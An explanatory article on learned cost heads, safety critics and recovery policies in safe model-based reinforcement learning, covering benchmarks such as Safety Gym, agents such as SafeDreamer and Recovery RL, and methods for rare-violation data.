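# Learned cost and constraint-violation predictors in safe model-based reinforcement learning

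## World models, cost signals and prediction heads

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. Safe reinforcement learning also requires some measure of harm to stay within a limit. In the model-based version, the agent also learns a world model, a network that predicts how its situation will change when it acts, and uses those predictions to choose or improve its behaviour. Many recent systems attach small networks to the world model to predict only harm, such as a collision, a broken rule or a cost.

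In one example task, a small robot with a camera should drive across a flat floor to a green circle while staying off several hazards, which are patches of floor between it and the goal. At every time step, the robot receives a 64 by 64 pixel image and sends two numbers to its motors, one for turning and one for driving. It earns reward for getting closer to the goal, and the environment records a cost of 1 for each step in which it touches a hazard and 0 otherwise. Driving straight across the hazards would often be quickest, so to avoid them the robot uses a learned cost predictor to estimate, before it moves, whether the next second or two of driving will put it on one.

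### The constrained problem

At time step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that turns states into actions, in practice a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Most algorithms discount that sum, multiplying a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) sets $\gamma$ at 0.997 for the agent DreamerV3, so a reward 300 steps away counts for about 40 per cent as much as an immediate one.

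The usual way to add safety is the constrained Markov decision process, which gives the environment a second number per step, the cost signal $c_t$, and caps its total. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed it as the field's standard formalism. For an episode of $T$ steps and a cost budget $b$ the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le b .$$

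When the cost of each step is 0 or 1, the second sum counts harmful steps. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a budget of 25, which allows the robot to spend 2.5 per cent of a 1,000-step episode on hazards. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) points out that the constraint can also be read as a bound on the probability of visiting harmful states.

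Because the constraint is on expected cost, an agent that incurs no cost in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth meets a budget of 25 exactly. Ray and colleagues list stricter alternatives: a cap on the probability that total cost exceeds some level, a cap on the average over the worst outcomes, or a separate cap in every state. Most work on learned cost heads nevertheless uses expected cost. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) defines the constraint with discounted costs but reports undiscounted episode totals, so $b$ does not mean quite the same thing in the theory and in the results.

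### Why cost stays apart from reward

Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward each time the robot touches a hazard is simpler than using a constraint, but the penalty may be too small to prevent unsafe behavior. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If a designer fixes the fine before training and the pay per trip is high, reckless driving can be the best policy. In the constrained version, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. Because the limit is expressed in collisions, a safety engineer can discuss it without knowing anything about the reward.

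Ray and colleagues argue that nobody can work out the right penalty from a desired safety level before running the algorithm. If the penalty is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They add that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, below which further reductions in cost no longer make the system usefully safer. A threshold can express this, but there is no standard way to express it in a weighted sum. They also conjecture that cost functions transfer between tasks better than reward functions, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building.

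Separate predictions of reward and cost can also be read individually. If a network learns only their combined total, a prediction of 5 could mean 5 units of reward and no harm, or 15 units of reward and ten harmful steps.

One objection to using constraints is that somebody still has to write the cost function, and if it omits a kind of harm, the agent is free to cause that harm. On this view, constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want from one function to another. Ray and colleagues accept that the problem remains, but reply that methods for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too. That seems right, but it means that a cost predictor's error rate covers only the harms that someone chose to label.

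### Inside a recurrent world model

The robot's camera shows only what is in front of it, and each image contains thousands of numbers that have little bearing on the task. A latent world model compresses the history of images and actions into a latent state, a much shorter vector, and makes its predictions there. Most systems in this field are based on the recurrent state-space model, which *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced with an agent called PlaNet. DreamerV3 uses a later version, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still treats it as representative of latent world models.

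Let $x_t$ be the camera image. The core of DreamerV3's world model is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{recurrent state:}\quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\\
\text{prior:}\quad & \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)\\
\text{posterior:}\quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The latent state is the pair $(h_t, z_t)$, where $h_t$ is a recurrent state that carries memory and $z_t$ is random. The model computes $h_t$ from $h_{t-1}$, $z_{t-1}$ and the last action, without using the new image. The prior gives a probability distribution over $z_t$ based on $h_t$ alone. The encoder then combines $h_t$ with the new image to give the posterior, an updated distribution over $z_t$.

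Suppose the robot turns left while a hazard is just outside the camera frame. The recurrent state can retain the hazard's position from an earlier frame. If a moving obstacle might have gone either way in the meantime, the prior can assign probability to both possibilities, and the posterior then concentrates on the one that the next frame shows. Hafner and colleagues found in the PlaNet experiments that good planning needed both the deterministic and the stochastic parts of the state. A purely deterministic model cannot represent several possible futures, and a planner easily exploits its inaccuracies, while a purely stochastic model has difficulty retaining information over many steps.

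Several smaller networks take the latent state as input. The decoder reconstructs the image, one head predicts the reward, and another predicts whether the episode continues. Safe variants such as SafeDreamer add a head that predicts the cost.

Training adjusts all these parts together, using recorded sequences of real experience. One group of loss terms penalises errors in the reconstructed image and in the heads' outputs. Another penalises the gap between prior and posterior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Hafner and colleagues split this penalty into two terms. One, with weight 1, moves the prior towards the posterior, so that the model learns to predict what the image will show. The other, with weight 0.1, moves the posterior towards the prior, so that the latent state becomes easier to predict.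 This second term could strip the latent state of information about the image, since a state that records nothing is trivial to predict. DreamerV3 therefore switches off both terms once the divergence falls below about 1.44 bits, and the reconstruction loss keeps information about the image in the latent state.

After training, the model can run without new camera images. It starts from the latent state of a real observation, takes an action, updates $h$, samples $\hat z$ from the prior, and repeats. This produces an imagined rollout, a sequence of future latent states, without acting in the real environment. At each step the heads predict a reward and a cost. The decoder is not needed, so the procedure takes little compute. The original Dreamer agent, introduced in *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), could produce thousands of rollouts in parallel.

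At the tenth step of a rollout, a learned cost head makes its prediction from a state that a learned model has produced from nine earlier predictions. The PlaNet paper lists the familiar difficulties with learned models: errors that accumulate over many steps, failure to cover several possible futures, and overconfidence outside the training data. Any of these can make a dangerous path look safe, even if the cost head works perfectly on real observations.

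### Planning at decision time and training in imagination

PlaNet chooses each action by planning with rollouts in its world model, without a policy network. It samples many candidate action sequences from a broad distribution, rolls each one out, and adds up the predicted rewards. It then refits the distribution to the best candidates and samples again. After a few iterations, the robot carries out the first action, receives a new image, and plans again.

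Dreamer and its successors use the world model to train a policy network in advance. They generate rollouts from states in past experience, let the policy network choose the imagined actions, and adjust it towards higher predicted return. DreamerV3 predicts 16 steps ahead, and a second network, the critic, estimates the return beyond that. When the robot moves, the policy network picks an action without lookahead. Huang and colleagues call this background planning, and they call looking ahead before each action online planning. They build a version of SafeDreamer for each.

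A planner can use a harm predictor to reject a particular manoeuvre before the robot performs it, and an engineer can log the predicted cost that ruled it out. A policy trained in imagination has learned from thousands of cost predictions, but the basic method does not check a prediction before the robot acts. However, planning takes more computation per step, and a planner with a short horizon can miss a hazard just beyond it.

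### What the predictors predict

A cost head predicts the cost of a single step from the latent state. A safety critic predicts the future cost, or the discounted probability of a future violation, under a given policy. A failure classifier is a network whose output is negative when a latent state already violates a constraint. The safety value is the classifier's lowest future output if the agent acts as safely as it can, so a negative safety value means failure cannot be avoided. A cost volume, used in driving, is a grid that gives the predicted cost of a vehicle being at each position at each future time.

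These quantities can differ at the same moment and all be correct. When the robot is half a metre from a hazard and moving towards it at speed, the cost head should output 0, because the robot is not touching anything yet. The safety critic should output a high number if the current policy tends to keep driving. The safety value should be positive if braking could still prevent contact and negative if it could not. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists confusing reward (the immediate payoff) with value (the long-run payoff) among the field's practical pitfalls, and the same mistake is just as easy to make with cost.

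### Misses, false alarms and precision

To turn a predicted number into a warning, a designer sets a threshold and treats anything beyond it as an alarm. Comparing alarms with what really happened gives four counts: harmful cases with an alarm ($TP$), harmful cases without one ($FN$), safe cases with an alarm ($FP$) and safe cases without one ($TN$). Then

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{FN}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}.$$

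The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the predictor classifies as safe. The false alarm rate is the share of safe cases that it classifies as harmful. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct.

Precision depends heavily on how common harm is, so a precision figure is hard to interpret without that frequency. Suppose 25 steps in an episode of 1,000 are harmful, and a predictor has a miss rate of 20 per cent and a false alarm rate of 4 per cent. It raises 20 correct alarms and 39 false ones, a precision of 34 per cent. For a less safe agent with 150 harmful steps, the same rates give 120 correct alarms and 34 false ones, a precision of 78 per cent. The predictor's alarms therefore become less reliable as the agent becomes safer, even though the predictor is no worse at telling harmful steps from safe ones.

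### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

The robot at the start of this section comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that OpenAI released in November 2019. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) lists it among the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. Its three robots are Point, which turns and drives in a plane; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. In the Goal task the robot moves to a series of target positions, in Button it presses whichever button is lit, and in Push it pushes a box to a target. Obstacles include flat hazard zones, fragile vases, rigid pillars and moving objects called gremlins. Level 0 has no unsafe objects, level 1 has some and level 2 has many. Each environment's name combines the robot, task and level, so PointGoal1 is the Point robot on the Goal task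 at level 1. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode so that an agent can't memorise one safe route.

Ray and colleagues recommend measuring average reward per episode, average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training. The cost rate captures harm the agent causes while still learning. In their comparison, any agent that exceeds the cost budget ranks below every agent that stays within it. Low cost alone is weak evidence that an agent performs well. Huang and colleagues note that the agent starts each episode in a safe region, so a robot that never moves satisfies the constraint.

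The tasks require a trade-off between speed and safety. Averaged over the 18 environments with constraints, adding an adjustable penalty to an algorithm cut its excess over the budget to 2.6 per cent of the unconstrained level, but also cut its reward to 24 per cent.

Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym by Ji and colleagues, rebuilds the tasks on maintained simulation software and adds more robots, speed limits, teams of agents and more realistic camera-only scenes. An unconstrained agent incurred a cost of about 48 per episode on PointGoal1 and about 151 on PointButton1, against a budget of 25. The version with an adjustable penalty still incurred about 38 on PointGoal1 and earned less than half the unconstrained agent's reward.

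Comparisons between papers need care because the test setups differ. As and colleagues tested their agent, LAMBDA, on Safety Gym with a single first-person view, whereas Huang and colleagues gave SafeDreamer both a forward and a rear view in Safety-Gymnasium and lowered the budget from 25 to 2. Ji and colleagues themselves warn that results may not carry over to complex real-world applications. One reason they may not is that the simulator computes the exact cost of every step, so the predictors learn from perfect labels, which a robot in a warehouse or on a road would rarely have.

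## Training a head to predict the cost of one step

A cost head is a small network $C_\phi$ that estimates the cost $c_t$ of a step from the latent state $m_t = (h_t, z_t)$. SafeDreamer's reward head has the same form and input. In the hazard task, the reward changes a little at every step as the robot moves towards or away from the goal, whereas the cost stays at 0 for long stretches and then jumps to 1 for a few steps. A cost head can therefore have a low average error without detecting any hazards.

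A hand-written rule can sometimes replace the cost head. On tasks where the robot receives a short vector of readings instead of images, SafeDreamer decodes each imagined latent state back into readings and computes the cost from those. If one reading were the distance to the nearest hazard, the rule would only have to compare it with the hazard's radius. SafeDreamer's good results on these tasks are therefore not evidence of how accurate its cost head is. Huang and colleagues set the cost budget to 0 on these tasks but to 2 on camera tasks, because a learned head can output a small positive number even when the robot is safe. SafeDreamer's planner averages the predicted cost over 15 imagined steps and scales it up to a full episode. Over 1,000 steps, a constant overestimate of 0.002 per step would use up a budget of 2, and with a budget of 0 the planner might reject every path.

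### The joint loss

SafeDreamer trains the cost head together with the rest of the world model. In the notation of the previous section, with $\mathrm{sg}$ for an operation that treats its argument as a constant, training minimises

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\sum_{t}\Big[\,&0.1\,\mathrm{KL}\big(z_t \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(\hat z_t)\big)+0.5\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{sg}(z_t)\,\|\,\hat z_t\big)\\
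&-\beta_o\ln O_\phi(x_t\mid m_t)-\beta_r\ln R_\phi(r_t\mid m_t)-\beta_c\ln C_\phi(c_t\mid m_t)\Big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line keeps the prior and posterior close. The second line penalises the model for giving low probability to the image, reward and cost that the robot recorded. All three $\beta$ weights are 1.

The cost term also changes the latent state, because its gradients flow back through the head into the encoder and the recurrent network. If the encoder gives the same latent state to an image of the robot touching a hazard and an image of it stopping just short, the head must give both the same output, which will be wrong for at least one of them. To lower the cost loss further, training has to change the encoder so that the two latent states differ. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) trains a failure classifier through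 the whole world model for the same reason, but says only that this works "in theory".

The effect may be weak in practice. If 1 per cent of steps are violations, a head that outputs 0.01 everywhere has an average loss of 0.056. Perfect predictions would therefore lower the total loss by at most 0.056 per step, while the image term adds up errors over thousands of pixel values. Huang and colleagues found that the agent's cost did not fall on PointGoal1 when they removed the image reconstruction loss, and that a larger random part $z_t$ reduced cost more on PointGoal2. Both results suggest that much of the hazard information enters the latent state through image reconstruction. However, these experiments measured the agent's behaviour and not the head's errors, so a generally worse world model could also explain the first result.

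### Choosing the output and the input

The cost $c$ in Safety Gym is always 0 or 1, so As and colleagues made LAMBDA's cost head a binary classifier. Such a head outputs a probability $p$ and is usually trained with the binary cross-entropy loss, $-c\ln p-(1-c)\ln(1-p)$. A regression head can instead output any real number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives sample code that trains a cost output on its squared error, with half the weight of the reward and dynamics errors.

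When the cost is 0 or 1, cross-entropy and squared error both reach their minimum at the true probability of a violation, so the choice between them would hardly matter with unlimited data. They differ in how heavily they penalize confident misses. If a violation occurs where the head output 0.01, the cross-entropy is 4.6 and the squared error is 0.98. At an output of 0.0001, the cross-entropy doubles to 9.2, while the squared error barely rises, to 1.00. Regression suits graded costs, such as how far a vehicle exceeds the speed limit, but its output can be negative. A planner that sums predicted costs could then let an erroneous negative prediction cancel out a real hazard.

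Some heads also take an action as input. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Its cost head takes the current latent state and a proposed block of eight actions, and outputs the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. It makes these predictions before the world model generates any of those steps, so rollout errors cannot affect them. However, the head must learn how the actions move the robot, whereas a head that reads only the latent state can rely on the world model for this.

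A head without an action input can still predict costs that depend on the action, since $h_t$ is computed from the previous action. Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on a racing game with a cost of 1 for each step in which a wheel skids from excessive force. DreamerV3, which ignores cost, averaged a cost of 580 per episode. SafeDreamer averaged 0.04 and kept about 98 per cent of the reward.

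### Why rare harm is hard to learn

Suppose a log of 10,000 steps contains 100 violations. A head that always outputs "safe" is 99 per cent accurate but misses every violation. A second head, with a miss rate of 10 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, detects 90 violations and raises 495 false alarms, so its precision is about 15 per cent. Its accuracy is just under 95 per cent, which is lower than the first head's.

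Researchers therefore often report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is 1 minus the miss rate. The useless head scores 0 and the other about 0.26. F1 still treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which safety engineers rarely want.

The imbalance gets worse as training succeeds. The unconstrained agent on PointGoal1 touched hazards on nearly 5 per cent of its steps, whereas an agent that meets a budget of 2 touches them on at most 0.2 per cent. New experience then contains few violations, and their share of the stored data shrinks. As and colleagues observed this with LAMBDA. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) reports the same pattern in games, where lost games became rare in the world model's training data once the policy had learned to win. If the head gets worse as a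 result, the policy may drift back towards the hazards, and the robot would have to commit new violations before the head could learn from them.

Cost heads are also inaccurate early in training. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a cost model with binary cross-entropy in a simulated maze. After a warm start of 30,000 steps, the model identified only 20 to 30 per cent of the hazardous states, and it took about 500,000 steps to reach an F1 score the paper treats as competent. The paper measured that score on data from a random policy, which may visit quite different states from a trained one.

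### Reweighting and resampling

The simplest remedy is to multiply the loss on unsafe steps by a weight $w>1$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cost}}=-\,w\,c\ln p-(1-c)\ln(1-p).$$

LAMBDA does this, but the paper's appendix gives no value for $w$ and refers readers to the released code for implementation details. Huang and colleagues tried several weights in SafeDreamer and concluded that a higher weight might help to reduce cost, and that designers should tune it for each environment. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* weights each class by the inverse square root of its frequency. If 1 per cent of steps are violations, an unsafe step then counts about ten times as much as a safe one, compared with 99 times under plain inverse weighting.

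Reweighting has a side effect that is easy to overlook. If the true probability of a violation is $q$, the weighted loss is lowest at

$$p=\frac{wq}{wq+1-q}.$$

With $w=10$, the head learns to output about 9 per cent for a step whose true risk is 1 per cent. A planner that adds up these outputs over 1,000 such steps would predict 92 violations instead of 10. A designer who wants to compare the total with a cost budget must either invert the formula first or accept the overestimate as a safety margin.

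Resampling changes the data instead. Oversampling adds copies or synthetic variants of unsafe examples, and undersampling discards safe ones. Some agents keep safe and unsafe experience in separate buffers so that they can draw from both. *Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring* (Ayotunde, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 such remedies with its own on simulated drone flights. Its predictor takes short windows of position and heading data as input and uses no world model. A window counts as unsafe if the drone comes within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. Safe windows outnumber unsafe ones by about 76 to 1 in the training data.

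| Training data or loss | Precision | Miss rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 87% | 50% | 0.633 |
| Class weighting | 84% | 50% | 0.627 |
| Synthetic unsafe windows (SMOTE) | 56% | 42% | 0.556 |
| Random removal of safe windows | 44% | 41% | 0.499 |
| Uncertainty-guided relabelling | 79% | 19% | 0.801 |

The standard resampling methods caught somewhat more unsafe windows but lost so much precision that F1 fell. The class weighting result provides little evidence about reweighting, because the procedure selected weights of about 1 to 1.

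The last row shows the method that Ayotunde and colleagues propose. They train a network to recognise erratic flying, then relabel some of the most erratic safe windows as unsafe. On the test set, this cuts missed unsafe windows from about 280 to 100 but raises false alarms from about 40 to 120. The relabelled windows came within 1.9 metres of an obstacle on average, compared with 10.9 metres for the other safe windows, so the method in effect treats near misses as extra examples of harm. It needs a second set of labels for erratic behaviour, which experts supplied for the drone data. The gain was much smaller on a walking robot with a milder imbalance of about 3 to 1, where F1 rose from 0.450 to 0.522 on a test set with only 22 unsafe windows.

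### Counting severe misses more heavily

A single miss rate treats a scrape and a serious crash alike. Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, assigns a cost of 1 to straying from the path, 5 to a near miss and 25 to a collision, and defines three metrics based on these costs. High-severity recall is the share of near misses and collisions that the predictor detects. The cost detection rate is

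$$\text{CDR}=1-\frac{\text{total cost of missed failures}}{\text{total cost of all failures}}.$$

Cost-weighted F1 is an F1 score in which each detected or missed failure of cost $c$ counts $1+c$ times. Suppose a robot strays ten times and collides once, and the predictor misses only the collision. The predictor's ordinary recall is 91 per cent, but its cost detection rate is 29 per cent.

Ferzana also used the costs in training, giving each example a weight of $1+2c$. The predictors forecast failures over roughly the next five seconds, a longer horizon than a cost head's single step. In 2,000 simulated episodes, the weighting raised a linear classifier's high-severity recall from 0.851 to 0.985 and cut the total cost of its misses from 1,940 to 313, but its false alarm rate rose from 14.3 to 33.3 per cent. Changing only the alarm threshold of a standard classifier gave a recall of 0.918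 with 23.7 per cent false alarms, so at least some of the improvement probably comes from raising more alarms.

Ferzana then made the weights depend on speed, distance to obstacles and sensor quality. At a false alarm rate of about 33 per cent, high-severity recall was nearly the same with these adaptive weights (0.986) as with fixed ones (0.984). The study does not compare weighted and unweighted training at matched false alarm rates. The main simulation produced no collisions, so Ferzana ran another with a less cautious controller. There, fixed weights raised the share of collisions detected from 85.0 to 96.6 per cent, but false alarms rose from 23.5 to 41.3 per cent. With adaptive weights, the share detected was 98.4 per cent, but 80 per cent of safe cases triggered false alarms.

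### Spreading one stop signal over earlier steps

So far, every step has had its own label. In practice, a human supervisor may only press a stop button when something goes wrong, which leaves a label of 1 at the end of the episode and zeros everywhere else. The mistake that caused the problem may have come many steps earlier. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse et al., 2026) spreads that single label back over the steps before it.

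They train a recurrent network $\hat C$ to predict, from the first part of an episode, whether the whole episode will end in a violation. The inferred cost of each step is the change in that prediction,

$$\tilde c_t=\hat C_t-\hat C_{t-1}+\delta_t ,$$

where $\hat C_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, and the prediction before the first step is 0. The correction $\delta_t$ is 0 except at the last step, where it makes up the gap between the final prediction and the true label. Suppose the predictions in a four-step unsafe episode are 0.05, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.85. The inferred costs are then 0.05, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.60, where the last includes a correction of 0.15. They add up to exactly 1, however poor the network's predictions are.

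Gelo and colleagues prove that the same policies satisfy the budget before and after the change, because the totals match. The proof sums undiscounted costs, although they define their constrained problem with discounted costs. Under discounting, moving a cost to an earlier step makes it count for more, so the equivalence is only approximate. Unlike an ordinary one-step cost, the inferred cost measures how much a step raised the predicted chance of a later violation, and it is negative when that chance falls. A cost head could learn from these labels, but it would need a regression output.

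Gelo and colleagues tested the method without a world model, on simulated highway driving and a robot arm, with 5,000 recorded episodes for each. The inferred costs cut violation rates roughly fivefold. On the highway task, they did better than both the raw stop labels and a classifier trained with focal loss, a form of cross-entropy that gives less weight to easy examples. The drop in reward on that task was not statistically significant, but with five training runs a moderate drop could easily go undetected. The method finds situations that tend to precede violations, which may not be the actions that cause them.

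They also tested two kinds of label noise on the highway task. In one test they moved each stop signal by up to 15 steps in either direction, and in the other they flipped the labels of a random 20 per cent of episodes. Violation rates changed less with the inferred costs than with the raw labels or the classifier. Rewards stayed stable, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the noise did not change the recorded rewards.

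The effect of wrong labels probably depends on which examples are mislabelled. Ayotunde and colleagues relabelled safe drone windows, and even when they changed more than a tenth of the training labels, F1 was 0.727, compared with 0.633 for the original labels. Those changes were concentrated in erratic flights, whereas random flips can mark ordinary driving as dangerous.

### Generating costs when violation data are scarce

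Reweighting and redistribution both need some recorded violations, because a head cannot learn to recognise an event that never appears in its data. In a factory or on a road, people usually step in before anything goes wrong, so the records may contain almost no violations. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written description of the safety rule instead.

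The method, PROCO, asks a large language model to turn the description into a cost function that is stricter than the real rule. The function must then flag every step in a set of up to 100 unsafe examples, but only a moderate share of the safe data. If it fails, the language model receives the results and tries again. PROCO also trains an ensemble of dynamics models on the safe data. It starts imagined rollouts from recorded states, adds random noise to the actions, and keeps only the rollouts that break the rule, which supply the missing examples of harm.

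Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing algorithms and tested them on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, after removing the unsafe data from the training sets. With FISOR, one of the three, average cost fell from 10.70 to 0.60, where 1 or less counts as safe, and the number of tasks with a safe result rose from 0 to 15. Average reward also fell, from 0.50 to 0.14. On CarGoal2 it fell from 0.80 to 0.03, so on some tasks the agent became safe but achieved very little.

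Xue and colleagues compared PROCO's judgements with those of a FISOR model trained on plentiful unsafe data. PROCO almost never classified a state as safe when the FISOR model classified it as unsafe. This is encouraging, although the FISOR model is also learned and can be wrong. In other tests, safety worsened when they left out the imagined rollouts, the extra strictness or the check on the generated function. Results were also less safe with DeepSeek R1 as the language model than with o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the full set of unsafe data restored, PROCO still made the agent safer, but the agent earned less reward.

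PROCO's cost function, like SafeDreamer's rule for low-dimensional tasks, needs inputs with a known meaning, such as positions and speeds. It cannot use raw camera images or latent states, and Xue and colleagues leave visual tasks to future work with vision-language models.

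## Safety critics and recovery policies

Even with a perfect cost head, a robot can drive into a hazard that lies beyond its planning horizon. SafeDreamer's planner looks 15 steps ahead, so if the robot is already moving too fast to avoid a hazard it will reach at step 20, the planner correctly predicts zero cost at every step of the rollout. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) describes the same problem in walking robots, where a scuffed foot may do no immediate harm but make a fall unavoidable several steps later. Longer rollouts help only up to a point, because their errors accumulate. A safety critic instead estimates all future harm as a single number, and SafeDreamer trains one for cost.

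### Cumulative cost and probability of violation

Researchers use the name "safety critic" for two different predictions. One is the expected cumulative cost under a policy $\pi$:

$$Q_{\text{cost}}^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k}c_{t+k}\Big].$$

The other is the discounted probability of violation. If $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation, then

$$Q_{\text{risk}}^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\gamma^{N}\big],$$

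where $\gamma^N$ counts as 0 if no violation ever happens.

Suppose the robot has just driven onto a wide hazard and needs ten steps to cross it. With $\gamma=0.95$, the cumulative cost is about 8.0 and the violation score is 1. If the robot only clips the edge for one step, both are 1. A designer with a cost budget needs the cumulative cost, while the violation score suits harm that must not happen even once, such as a fall. If the episode ends at the first failure, the two predictions coincide, because an episode can then contain at most one failure and the expected number of failures equals the probability of failing. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact.

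The update rule for the violation score follows from two cases. If the current state is already a violation, then $c=1$, $N=0$ and the score is 1. If it is not, the first violation is one step further away than it will be from the next state, so the score is $\gamma$ times the next state's expected score. Together these give

$$Q(s,a)=c+(1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that the policy takes there. The rule for cumulative cost is the same without the factor $(1-c)$. That factor stops the count at the first violation and keeps the score between 0 and 1.

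To train the critic, the algorithm takes a recorded step, computes the right-hand side with a slowly updated copy of the network, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its score and that value. If a robot always drives straight toward a hazard, the network first learns a score of 1 at the hazard, then 0.95 one step before it and 0.90 two steps before it. The violation label and any errors in later scores both spread backwards this way.

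### Reading the score as a probability

With $\gamma=0.95$, a violation that is certain to occur in 20 steps scores $0.95^{20}\approx 0.36$. A 36 per cent chance of a violation now gets the same score, as does a 60 per cent chance of one in 10 steps. The score combines how likely a violation is with how soon it would occur, and the two cannot be separated from the score alone. A violation that is certain to occur in 60 steps scores less than 0.05, which could be mistaken for low risk.

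A correct score is never higher than the true probability of an eventual violation, so a score of 0.36 means a chance of at least 36 per cent. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) point out in *Recovery RL* that the two are equal when $\gamma=1$ and episodes end at the first violation. For a smaller $\gamma$, the score is the probability that a violation comes before a random cut-off, which has a $1-\gamma$ chance of coming at each step.

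Discounting also limits how early a warning can come. If the system raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$, even a violation that is certain to happen triggers the alarm only when it is within about $\ln\varepsilon/\ln\gamma$ steps. With $\gamma=0.95$ and $\varepsilon=0.36$, that is about 20 steps.

### How Recovery RL works

Recovery RL uses a safety critic to decide when a recovery policy should take over from the policy that is learning the task. Thananjeyan and colleagues took the critic from SQRL, which Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in *Learning to be Safe* (2020). That paper cites a 2008 paper by Hans and colleagues, which had already paired a learned "safety function" with a "backup policy" for returning a plant from a critical state to a safe one. Recovery RL trains the critic and the recovery policy on recorded violations before the robot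 attempts its task, and it works with camera images as well as position readings.

Thananjeyan and colleagues first recorded violations on purpose. For navigation tasks, they placed the agent at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a gripper has to pull a red block out from among others without toppling any, they guided the gripper towards the block and added random noise to its movements once it was close. The recordings do not have to show the robot succeeding. The algorithm uses them to train two copies of the critic and a first version of the recovery policy. It then uses the higher of the two critics' scores.

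The robot then starts to learn its task. At each step, the task policy, which is optimized only for reward, proposes an action, and the critic scores it. If the score is at or below the threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, it carries out an action from the recovery policy, which selects actions only to lower the critic's score. Thananjeyan and colleagues built two versions of the recovery policy. One is a network that outputs an action directly. The other plans with a learned dynamics model and picks the action sequence with the lowest total critic score over the next 5 to 15 steps. On tasks with camera input, the dynamics model predicts latent states, so this version of Recovery RL uses a world model.

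Suppose the task policy proposes driving forward, but the recovery policy turns the robot left instead. The algorithm stores the left turn and its outcome for training the critic and the recovery policy. It stores the proposal to drive forward with the outcome of the left turn for training the task policy. The task policy can then learn that proposing to drive forward at this spot results in a left turn. If its data contained the left turn instead of the proposal, it would never learn what follows from its own proposal and might keep repeating it.

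Thananjeyan and colleagues chose values of $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 0.85 and thresholds between 0.05 and 0.35, depending on the task. With these settings, even a perfect critic would warn of a violation that was certain to happen only two to eight steps ahead. A higher $\gamma$ would give earlier warnings, but their plots show that if it is too high, large scores spread across so many states that safe and unsafe ones become hard to tell apart.

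### How well Recovery RL worked

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with an unconstrained agent and with five methods that train a single policy for both reward and safety, using six simulated tasks and ten training runs per method. They added 1 to the number of successes and to the number of violations, then divided the first by the second. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times higher than that of the next best method. The ratio is a poor measure of absolute safety, though, because an agent with 1,000 successes and 99 violations scores almost the same as one with 100 successes and 9 violations.

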